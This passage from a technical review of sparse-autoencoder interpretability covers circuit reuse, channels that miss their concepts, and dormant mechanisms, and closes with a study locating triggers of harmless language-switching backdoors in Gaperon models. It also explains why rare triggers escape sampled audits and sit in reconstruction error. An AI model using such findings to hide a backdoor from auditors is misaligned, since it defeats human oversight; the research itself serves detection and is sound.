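| Task | What the model has to do | Reuse | Accuracy lost, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | 41% | All of it |
| CopyColors | Answer a multiple-choice question about a colour stated in the prompt | 29% | 55–72% |
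| Indirect object identification | Complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | 22% | None |
| ARC Easy and ARC Challenge | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 2–5% | 55–72% |
| Boolean Logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | 2–5% | Almost none, but accuracy was already near chance |

Average reuse was 17.3%. At P = 75%, no task exceeded 8.4%, so channels that appear in half of the circuits rarely appear in three-quarters of them.

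How much circuits overlap is a poor guide to how much their shared channels matter. The ARC circuits share very few channels, but removing those few lowers accuracy to about what the model would get by guessing among four options. Those channels may have little to do with science. The corrupted prompts for ARC contain the same question with the answers in a different order, so the scores favour channels that affect which letter the model picks.

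Ablating any set of channels can do some damage, so Li and Subramani also ablated equally many random channels, drawn from those with a nonzero score on at least one prompt. They define necessity as

(accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after ablating the task circuit) / normal accuracy

For addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks, necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75. Addition lost all its accuracy without its own circuit, so ablating random channels must have lowered its accuracy by at least a quarter. Ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31% on average, which may be little more than the effect of removing random channels. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy much more, so the shared channels are at least partly specific to the task.

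Neurons gave similar results. Their average reuse was 9.4%, and most of the difference from SAE channels comes from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for channels. Across all six tasks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by 28.3 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit for channels, and by 29.7 points more for neurons. The average task circuit had 226 channels or 2,242 neurons. This size comparison favours channels because the neuron circuits started out roughly ten times as large, with the top 10% of all neurons, about 24,000 per prompt.

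Whole components had a reuse of 91–100%, but much of this overlap is hard to avoid. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, so each prompt's circuit contains about 24. On addition, nearly all of these are MLP layers, and the model has only 26 MLP layers, so any two circuits of 24 MLP layers would have to share at least 22. Ablating one task's component circuit also damaged other tasks as much as its own, so these circuits mostly show that the model needs its MLP layers.

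### Names and templates

On indirect object identification (IOI), ablating all 256 channels in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani ablated each prompt's own top 10% of channels, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats (natural-log units). A loss of 12 nats divides the probability by about 160,000, and a loss of 20 nats divides it by almost 500 million.

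Li and Subramani conclude that the shared channels encode the prompt template, the fixed wording around the names, while the channels that select the right name differ from prompt to prompt. The second claim is easy to believe, because a channel that responds to "Mary" can't be active on a prompt about Jack and Kelly. Such a channel would lower the measured reuse even if the model handled both prompts in the same way.

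The first half can't be quite right, because the corrupted prompt in each contrast pair keeps the template and swaps the roles of the two names. A channel that encoded only the template would score zero, like channel B in the agreement example, and could not have entered the circuit. The shared channels must also respond to something that changes with the names, such as which name appears twice.

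The two ablations are also hard to compare. One removed 256 channels, and the other removed around a thousand or more that were chosen for their effect on that prompt. Accuracy can stay at 100% while the log-probability of the right name falls a long way, as long as no other token overtakes it. A fairer test would ablate 256 of the prompt's own channels that aren't in the task circuit and measure the effects of both ablations in nats.

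### Grouping prompts by their circuits

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for families among prompts for the same task. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two orders of the names. The indirect object comes first in one order ("Justin and Daniel … Daniel gave a snack to") and second in the other ("Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to"). They then traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model completed correctly.

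The method traces attention rather than SAE channels. It starts from the heads that contribute directly to the correct name and splits each head's input into signals, each the output of one earlier part of the model along one direction. It removes the most important signals one by one until the head's attention to the relevant token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and the method repeats the process on the heads that produced them.

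Franco and colleagues measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their connections not common to both, and grouped the prompts by these distances. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split into two clear families by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped by wording. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits tended only weakly to separate by name order, and circuits for the same template were hardly more alike than circuits for different templates.

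The families were clearest when the comparison included each signal's direction, and less clear when it included only the heads and MLP layers. Two prompts can use the same head for different purposes, which may help explain the very high reuse of whole components in Li and Subramani's study. One head in GPT-2 Small moves the correct name to the output in both families, but the signals it receives in one family point partly opposite to those it receives in the other. When the indirect object comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and this head responds to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure.

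A language model wrote these descriptions, and their median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 Small in a labelling test like the ones for SAE channels. The details could therefore be wrong even if the two families are real.

A model can also use similar mechanisms for prompts in different groups. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia circuits for two wordings from different groups, one about working at a place and one about commuting to it. Most of the signals were attached to different words but matched closely and came from the same heads, so the model seems to do much the same thing with both wordings. The claim that there is "no single circuit" for IOI therefore depends on how finely one distinguishes circuits. It is better supported for GPT-2 Small than for the other two models.

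Some methods deliberately look for one circuit per task. For example, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each later channel's activation from those of earlier channels, using a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. They fit it to all the prompts at once and say the result complements attribution graphs for single prompts. If a task has several families, the regression would blend them, and the penalty could remove a connection that matters only in a small family.

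### Modules that return across prompts

Even when reuse across a whole task is low, some groups of channels can recur very reliably. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found such groups in Gemma-2-2B using only a handful of prompts. The prompts covered three tasks: giving the capital, currency or language of 10 countries; translating 11 English words into three languages; and transforming 8 verbs, for example into the past tense.

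For each prompt, the analysis kept the channels that were among the five most active in their layer at any token. It connected two channels in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After discarding channels that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, it treated each connected group as a candidate module. A high correlation is easy to get in a short prompt. For example, two channels that are each active only at the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1. So the modules are often just channels that fire on the same word, and evidence about what the modules do has to come from interventions.

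The most important China module was identical whether the prompt asked about China's capital or its currency. The module for "language" was nearly the same for China and Nigeria. For countries and translations, Deng and colleagues then kept only the parts of a module that appeared in all the relevant prompts.

To test the modules, they reworded the questions, ablated the modules for what each question asked about, and amplified others. For example, if they ablate the "China" module and amplify the "Nigeria" module, a question about China's language should get the answer "English". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer after they swapped the modules for the subject (the country, word or verb), the relation (such as capital or language), or both.

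| Task | Subject changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These results are good evidence that the country modules work with a wording that wasn't used to find them. Using only the most influential channel for each country and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so the additional channels helped. For verbs, changing the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may represent these relations better than a fixed set of channels.

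The modules' success also depends on some choices that Deng and colleagues made by hand. They selected which modules stood for which concept, using different rules for different tasks, and tuned how strongly to amplify them. They included only tasks where the model answered every original question correctly, which ruled out several others. As with steering in general, success doesn't show that the model normally uses the modules this way.

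Ablating the country modules left accuracy at 100% on the verb task and on questions about other countries and relations, and at 93% on translation. The verb modules were less specific. Ablating them lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

The country modules also show how Li and Subramani's measure can understate consistency. Suppose 30 prompts ask for three facts about each of 10 countries. A "China" channel can appear in only three of the 30 circuits, and a "capital" channel in only ten. At P = 50%, neither belongs to the task circuit, although both appear for every prompt where they are relevant.

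### What could explain low reuse

Low reuse has at least three possible explanations. The model may use several mechanisms for one task, as GPT-2 Small seems to do for IOI. It may use one mechanism that is divided among many channels, with different channels active for different names or numbers. Or the scores may be noisy, so that different channels rank in the top 10% each time even though the model's computation hardly changes.

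There is some evidence that the scores are noisy. Li and Subramani scored nodes with both integrated gradients and RelP, the modified gradient that Arora and colleagues used for neurons. On the same prompt, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores for whole components averaged only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for one task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both were found with integrated gradients. In these comparisons, changing the scoring method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

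Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the selected channels do much more damage than random channels on four of the tasks. The two methods' estimates of reuse also broadly agree (a correlation of 0.92), although some of that agreement probably reflects the large gap between whole components and everything else.

Dividing the work among many channels could lower reuse in two ways. First, a larger dictionary tends to split one channel into several narrower ones, each of which would recur less often. Li and Subramani tested this by repeating three tasks with SAEs four times as large. Reuse stayed the same for CopyColors and IOI and fell slightly for addition, so splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause of low reuse. Second, prompts differ in content, such as the names "Mary" and "Kelly". Using larger SAEs wouldn't test for this, because the smaller ones may already have separate channels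 for the names.

A better test would compare the circuits for pairs of prompts that differ in only one way. For IOI, the three explanations predict different results.

| What changes between the two circuits | Several mechanisms | One mechanism, different channels for different names | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scoring method | High overlap | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Only the names | High overlap | Low overlap | Low overlap |
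| Only the wording or the order of the names | Low overlap between families | High overlap | Low overlap |

The first row sets a ceiling on the overlap to expect between different prompts. If two scorings of the same prompt share only a quarter of their channels, the same overlap between two different prompts is no evidence that the model treats them differently. For a few prompts, researchers could also directly measure the effect of ablating each top-scoring channel, which would show which scoring method to trust.

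Overlap alone might still mislead, as it did for the two Pythia wordings. Researchers could therefore take the channels that one prompt shares with others in its family and ablate them on prompts from another family. This should do similar damage in both families if they use the same mechanism, but little damage in the second if they use different ones, even where the channels are active.

Researchers can also write prompts on which two proposed mechanisms would give different answers. The standard account of IOI is that the model suppresses whichever name appears more than once. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this account by adding a remark that Mary was happy to the John and Mary prompt, just before John gives away the drink. Both names then appear twice, so repetition doesn't distinguish them. Another sentence about Mary makes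 hers the most repeated name, so suppressing that name would give the wrong answer, "John". If a model still answers "Mary", it must be using something other than a count of repetitions on those prompts.

For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the most likely explanation currently seems to be that different names activate different channels. Franco and colleagues found only weak families in that model, and the names vary between prompts. But their method didn't use SAE channels, and none of these studies compared SAE circuits for prompts that differ only in their names.

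## Channels that stay silent when their concept is present

Repeating an analysis on other prompts can also make a circuit look less consistent than it is, because a channel may be silent on a prompt that contains its concept. In that case the SAE has failed to detect the concept, and the silence is not evidence that the model's mechanism is inactive.

### How often channels fire on similar texts

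Measuring a channel's sensitivity from its label is unreliable, because a low result could just mean that the label is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore avoided labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each channel, they collected 15 passages in which it fires, each about 20 tokens long, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. If the passages all mention watermelons, the new texts might include a recipe for watermelon sorbet. The channel's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

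In SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 channels and 0.85–0.87 with about a million. So at the larger size, channels stay silent on about one in seven of the texts that should activate them. Sensitivity also fell as the number of channels grew in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared at smaller sizes.

Some channels with good labels did much worse than average. In one SAE with a million channels, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a labelling test. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

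These results depend on the new texts being similar to the original passages. To check this, human judges compared 102 texts with a channel's activating passages without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that hadn't activated the channel as indistinguishable from the passages, close to the 83% for real activating passages. They rated every text written for another channel as unrelated or only weakly related. The judges could still have overlooked a narrower property that the channel responds to. For example, a channel that detects watermelon only as food would score badly on texts about growing watermelons, even if it activated on every watermelon recipe.

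The study left out channels that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages and channels that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. This removed 51% of the channels at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The averages therefore describe channels that fire fairly often and need little context, which probably include few channels for something as complicated as deception.

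### Competition under TopK

Under TopK, stronger channels can push a channel out of the active set. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how this depends on k. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and tested whether channels that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. The table shows their results for what they call rare channels, which fire on 0.5–5% of activations. A near-tie means the scores just above and just below the cutoff differ by less than 0.01.

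| k | Sensitivity of rare channels | Examples with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made almost no difference. Selecting more channels makes some of them less reliable because a larger k puts the cutoff among lower scores, where many channels have similar scores and a small change in wording can reorder them. Of the selected channels closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

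Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that have more channels active at a time. This may be partly because the two studies cover different channels. In a million-channel SAE with 107 channels active at a time, the average channel fires on about 0.01% of tokens, so Huang and colleagues' rare channels would fire unusually often by comparison.

Another reason may be that Huang and colleagues ran the SAE on the average of the activations across all of a text's tokens. A channel that fires strongly on a single word contributes little to that average, so it may be much less likely to be in the top k than it would be at the word itself. Therefore, the loss of sensitivity could be smaller in ordinary use, where researchers read channels token by token.

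Huang and colleagues propose a repair that adds a term to the training loss. For a text x and its paraphrase x′, the term is

λ × average over the channels active on x of max(0, γ − (a(x′) − B))

where a(x′) is the channel's score on the paraphrase, B is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff there, λ is a weight, and γ is a target margin of 0.01. If B is 1.00, a channel that scores 0.70 on the paraphrase contributes 0.31 to the average, and one that scores 1.01 or more contributes nothing.

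On texts not used to develop the method, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare channels from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error grew by about 1%. It helped less in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B, where sensitivity fell from 0.647 to 0.639.

After the repair, channels were more likely to stay active on a paraphrase of the same text, but also on a paraphrase of some other text. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 0.238 to 0.248. Much of the gain in sensitivity may therefore come from channels firing more persistently, which doesn't necessarily make them better detectors.

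### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can divide one concept among several channels, which researchers call splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for channels that detect a token's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one channel for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone who knew only about the lowercase channel would see a zero on "Louise", even though the word starts with the letter L.

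Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts. It is a bigger problem if the model itself uses the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate channels for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general channel exists and usually works. Chanin and colleagues found a channel that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short". A different channel, which fires on variants of the word "short", supplies the first-letter information. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general channel's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much in the probe's direction.

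To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers had it name the word's first letter and measured how far the correct letter's logit exceeded the average logit of the other letters. Ablating the "short" channel reduced this difference far more than ablating any other channel. When they removed the part of the channel that lies along the probe's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the fact that "short" starts with "S" while the channel for that fact read zero.

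Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions p and c, each of length 1, and that the activation on the word "short" is p + c. The SAE can represent this in two ways:

Separate channels: p with activation 1, and c with activation 1, for a total of 2

Absorption: (p + c)/√2 with activation √2, for a total of about 1.4

The SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly with or without absorption. Absorption uses one channel instead of two and has a smaller total activation, so it reduces the sparsity penalty whether that penalty counts active channels or sums their activations. The same is true whenever one concept implies another. In a simulation with four known directions, the SAE of Chanin and colleagues recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one direction occurred only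 together with another.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the general channel is completely silent and a single other channel accounts for most of the effect. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to cases where the general channel only weakens or several channels share its role.

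Absorption causes systematic rather than random misses. The general channel in the example will read zero on "short" no matter how many sentences containing that word a researcher tries. Similarly, a channel for deception could read zero on every instance of one kind of deception if the SAE also has a narrower channel for that kind.

### Concepts that lie along a curve

A single direction may not be enough to represent a concept whose values have a natural order. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie along curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, which suggests that the model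 uses the curve.

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and a channel's encoder direction points at Wednesday, with a bias of −0.5. The channel's pre-activation is 0.5 for Wednesday, 0.12 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other four days. When the model represents Friday, the channel's activation is therefore zero, even though the model is representing a day of the week.

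Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement tiling, because different channels cover different parts of the curve. Ideally, an SAE would use a small, fixed group of channels for the whole curve, and their relative strengths would show the position along it. The five SAE designs they trained fell between tiling and this ideal, spreading each concept over many partly redundant channels. When the concept was the calendar year, most of the SAEs had some channels that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that responded to the decade.

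If an SAE tiles a concept, researchers need the whole group of channels to tell whether the concept is present. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues recorded each channel i as s_i = 1 when active and −1 when silent, and fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of channels. Each h_i accounts for how often a channel fires. J_ij is positive if two channels tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other channels. A strong value of either sign suggests that the two belong to the same concept. Channels for Wednesday and Saturday, for example, would rarely fire together.

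The method found groups of channels for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing decoder directions did not separate the groups, though that comparison covered only nine channels from three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround, because channels that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

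### What the SAE's training data include

A concept is unlikely to get its own channel if it is rare in the SAE's training data. If a concept occurs at a fraction p of the training tokens and adds a component of length s to the activation each time, giving it a channel lowers the average squared error by at most about p × s². For a concept that occurs at one in 100,000 tokens of web text and one in 1,000 tokens of chat, this maximum is 100 times as large for an SAE trained on chat as for one trained on web text.

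*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary report, describes a case of this in the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had found a single direction that strongly affects whether a model refuses a request. An SAE trained on web text couldn't reproduce this direction with a few interpretable channels, and its best refusal channel steered the model less effectively than the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat data did better at both.

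A 2025 comparison by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggests that training data explain only part of the problem. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training prompts included harmful requests, some with jailbreaks, and harmless prompts, some of which only looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. They tested on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training.

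An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even with the new jailbreaks. No single SAE channel separated even the training prompts well. Probes that used about 20 channels did well on the familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on the new ones.

The original SAEs were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, but not on any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on chats that included replies closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well. Adding the probe's own training prompts, including the harmful ones, to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, which is hard to explain if the SAEs' only problem was a lack of relevant examples.

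### Concepts left in the reconstruction error

Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which includes every channel. On familiar kinds of prompt, it scored only 0.0018 lower than the probe trained on the raw activation, but on new kinds it scored 0.048 lower. With the fine-tuned SAE, the gap on new kinds was still 0.039. The error therefore contains information that helps to recognise harmful intent behind an unfamiliar jailbreak, and a researcher who looked only at channels could not have found it.

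It is unclear whether the SAE should have had a channel for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such concept, and that the linear probe may combine many others. The SAE also helped them improve the data. One of its most predictive channels detected question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the SAE with the linear probe, so the probe benefited too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws about as well with simple methods that don't use SAEs.

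Ordinary probes also do better on a concept other than harmful intent. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE channels at detecting whether the model can distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

### How to check a zero

The simplest check is to paraphrase the prompt and see whether the channel fires. How informative this is depends on the channel's sensitivity. If its misses are independent, a channel with a sensitivity of 0.86 will stay silent on five relevant paraphrases only about once in 19,000 cases. With a sensitivity of 0.2, it will do so about a third of the time. Paraphrasing also fails to reveal absorption if every version contains whatever activates the narrower channel.

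Researchers can also check the channel's pre-activation. If it is just below the threshold or the TopK cutoff, a small change in the prompt might make the channel fire. A pre-activation far below the cutoff doesn't show that the concept is absent, because with absorption, the encoder learns to keep the general channel off in certain cases.

A linear probe on the raw activation doesn't depend on the dictionary's selection rule. Its score also splits exactly into contributions from the channels and from the error. If w is the probe's direction and d_i is the decoder direction of channel i, then

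w · x = Σ z_i (w · d_i) + w · b_dec + w · error

Take the word "short" again, with invented activations. On most words starting with "S", the general channel has an activation of 10 and a dot product of 0.6 with the probe, so it contributes 6. On "short" it contributes nothing, but the "short" channel has an activation of 50 and a dot product of 0.12, so it also contributes 6. The probe detects the concept, and the split shows which channel carries it. The possible causes of a zero should give different results:

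| Why the expected channel reads zero | Its pre-activation | Probe score | Main source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It narrowly missed the cutoff | Just below the cutoff | High | The error or similar channels |
| Splitting or absorption | Possibly far below | High | Narrower channels |
| The concept lies along a curve | Possibly far below | High, if the probe covers the whole curve | Channels for that part of the curve |
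| The SAE didn't learn the concept | No suitable channel to read | High | The error or many loosely related channels |
| The concept is absent | Low | Low | None |

Training the probe takes labelled examples of the concept, which researchers may not have. They would still need an intervention to show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

The size of the reconstruction error is a cruder guide. An unusually large error on one prompt suggests that the dictionary lacks something the prompt contains. A small error is less informative because it can still hide a missing concept. If the activation has length 10 and the error has length 3, the SAE accounts for about 91% of the squared length, but the error could contain all of a concept with length 1. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well an SAE does on other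 tasks.

Finally, researchers can check a silent channel against a second SAE. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can have quite different channels. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, two such SAEs with 131,000 channels each shared only 30% of them. If the second SAE has a reliable channel for the concept and that channel fires, the first SAE's channel probably missed the concept.

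If the concept's channels are silent in both SAEs, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because two SAEs with the same training data and sparsity penalty may miss it for the same reason. A smaller SAE trained on text closer to the prompts would be a more independent check. Smaller SAEs tend to have less absorption and higher sensitivity, but they are more likely to lack a channel for a narrow concept.

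## Mechanisms that the chosen prompts never switch on

A channel that always detects its concept will still read zero if none of the prompts contains that concept. A mechanism can likewise be dormant, meaning that the weights contain it but no prompt in the set triggers it. Linear probes and second SAEs can't detect a dormant mechanism either, because the activations on those prompts contain no sign of it. Researchers need prompts that trigger it, and they may not know which ones do.

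### A gate that stays closed

Interventions can miss a dormant mechanism too. Suppose that a model's output y depends on three channels with activations t, u and v:

y = t + 4 × max(0, u + v − 1.5)

Channel T matters on every prompt. Channels U and V each detect a different cue, and each has an activation of 1 when its cue is present and 0 otherwise. The second term is a gated mechanism that adds 2 to the output when both cues are present and nothing otherwise. The table shows what a researcher would measure with t = 1.

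| Cues in the prompt | u | v | u + v − 1.5 | Output | Gradient for U | Effect of setting U to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

If the prompt set contains only the first three kinds of prompt, U and V sometimes fire and may have accurate labels, but every test shows no effect from either. Their integrated gradients between any two of these prompts are also zero, because u + v never exceeds 1 on the path between them. A circuit that contains only channel T would get a perfect faithfulness score.

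On these prompts, y = t explains every recording and every ablation. Comparing prompts revealed the suppressed "can't answer" channels in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it doesn't reveal the gate here, because the gate contributes the same thing on every prompt in the first three rows.

Steering can open the gate if the researcher picks the right prompt and channel. Raising v from 0 to 1 on a prompt with the first cue increases the output by 2. On a prompt with neither cue, v would have to exceed 1.5 to open the gate, which is higher than any text makes it. An effect from steering v that high would show that the gate exists, but not that any real prompt opens it.

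### How much a silent sample rules out

Suppose a channel fires on a share p of all prompts of some kind. The chance that it stays silent on N independent prompts is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with silence at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

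Neuronpedia, a website with dashboards for the channels of many public SAEs, provides a realistic value for N, the number of prompts. Its dashboard for one Llama-3.1-8B channel uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from SlimPajama, a large text collection. If a channel is silent on all of them, it activates on fewer than about 3 in 24,576 prompts, or 1 in 8,192.

That leaves room for rare mechanisms. If one prompt in a million triggers a mechanism, the chance that it appears at least once in the sample is

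1 − (1 − 0.000001)^24,576 ≈ 2.4%

If a mechanism activates on about one in a million prompts, it would take about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that receives ten million similar prompts a day would trigger it about ten times a day.

The number of prompts is a safer choice for N than the sample's roughly 3.1 million tokens, which would give a bound of about one in a million tokens. Tokens in the same passage aren't independent. A passage about chess may activate a chess channel many times, while most passages never activate it. Even if we count tokens, the dead channels in the GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues, which were silent for 10 million tokens, could still fire up to three times in that many tokens, so some of them might respond to something rare.

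Reports that a channel was silent also need checking. The Neuronpedia dashboard displays "No Known Activations" for this channel but gives a density of 0.035%, which would be about 1,100 tokens in a sample of that size. The message probably means only that the site has no example texts to display.

The bound applies only to the kind of text in the sample. A researcher can run any number of 128-token passages without triggering a mechanism that activates only in long conversations. Similarly, if a secret phrase never occurs in web text, a bound estimated from web text is correct but gives no information about what happens when somebody types the phrase.

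### A backdoor that switches languages

Researchers can test their methods on a planted mechanism because they know what they should find. A common choice is a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models. One fixed phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

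Researchers trained SAEs on Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and compared each channel's activity on three kinds of text: 5,000 English prompts ending in a trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 samples of pretraining data without triggers. Without the translation requests, a channel for French, or for translation in general, might look like a trigger channel.

They scored each channel by its F1:

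F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the channel fires, and precision is the share of its firings that come from triggered prompts. One channel fired on 99.4% of the prompts with the French trigger, but those prompts accounted for only 21.3% of its firings, so its F1 was 0.35.

A channel with a high F1 detects the trigger. Antoun and colleagues tested whether such channels also control the behaviour by ablating up to ten of the best-scoring ones together on triggered prompts. They also steered with one channel at a time on 100 prompts that had no trigger. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the larger model, using SAEs whose training data contained extra triggered examples.

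| Trigger | Where the SAE reads | Best F1 | Prompts that switch language after steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
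| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

In all six rows, a channel detects the trigger almost perfectly, but only the channels in the residual stream have much control over the behaviour. This makes sense if several layers carry the trigger signal, because removing it from one layer's attention or MLP output would then change little.

Each row gives the best result from four SAEs, and the residual-stream results varied a lot between them. Only one of the four made the model switch to French on more than 4% of prompts. Two others couldn't be used for the French ablation test. Antoun and colleagues leave out the reconstruction error when they ablate, and with those two SAEs, that alone stopped the model from switching to French.

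In the SAE with the best French steering, the same channel was the best detector of both triggers. That channel therefore probably indicates that a trigger is present, while something else determines the language.

Gradient-based scores were also unreliable, even on triggered prompts. In the last layer, three channels with an F1 of at most 0.32 had some of the highest scores. But steering with them produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and ablating all three raised the rate of French on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these channels reflect an output language that has already been determined.

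### What remains visible without the trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. To approximate this, Antoun and colleagues trained more SAEs on text without triggers. At layer 15, these SAEs still had channels that detected the triggers fairly well, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with residual-stream channels produced French on 91% of ordinary prompts and German on 93%.

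The researchers used triggered prompts to find the channels, so these results are less encouraging than they sound. An auditor without the trigger could instead steer with every channel in turn and look for strange behaviour. That would probably turn up the channel that makes the model write French, but such a channel isn't suspicious in an English–French model. Earlier work that Antoun and colleagues cite found that the triggers reuse the model's ordinary language components. Much of the mechanism may therefore run on any French text, and the dormant part is the link from the trigger to those components.

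The SAEs trained without triggers seem to fail to capture that link. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the layer-15 activations with reconstructions from the SAEs that steered best, the triggers produced French on only 16% of prompts and German on none. The signal from the trigger must therefore be largely in the reconstruction error. At layer 26, some SAEs preserved the behaviour, and ablating channels, again selected by comparison with triggered prompts, reduced it from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

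One SAE has a channel that makes the model write German 93% of the time, so the model is capable of it. This also casts doubt on Antoun and colleagues' suggestion that steering towards German mostly failed because the models saw so little German in training. A likelier explanation is that the SAEs trained on extra triggered text learned to detect the German trigger, while the SAE trained without that text learned a channel for German itself.

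### A model with a hidden objective

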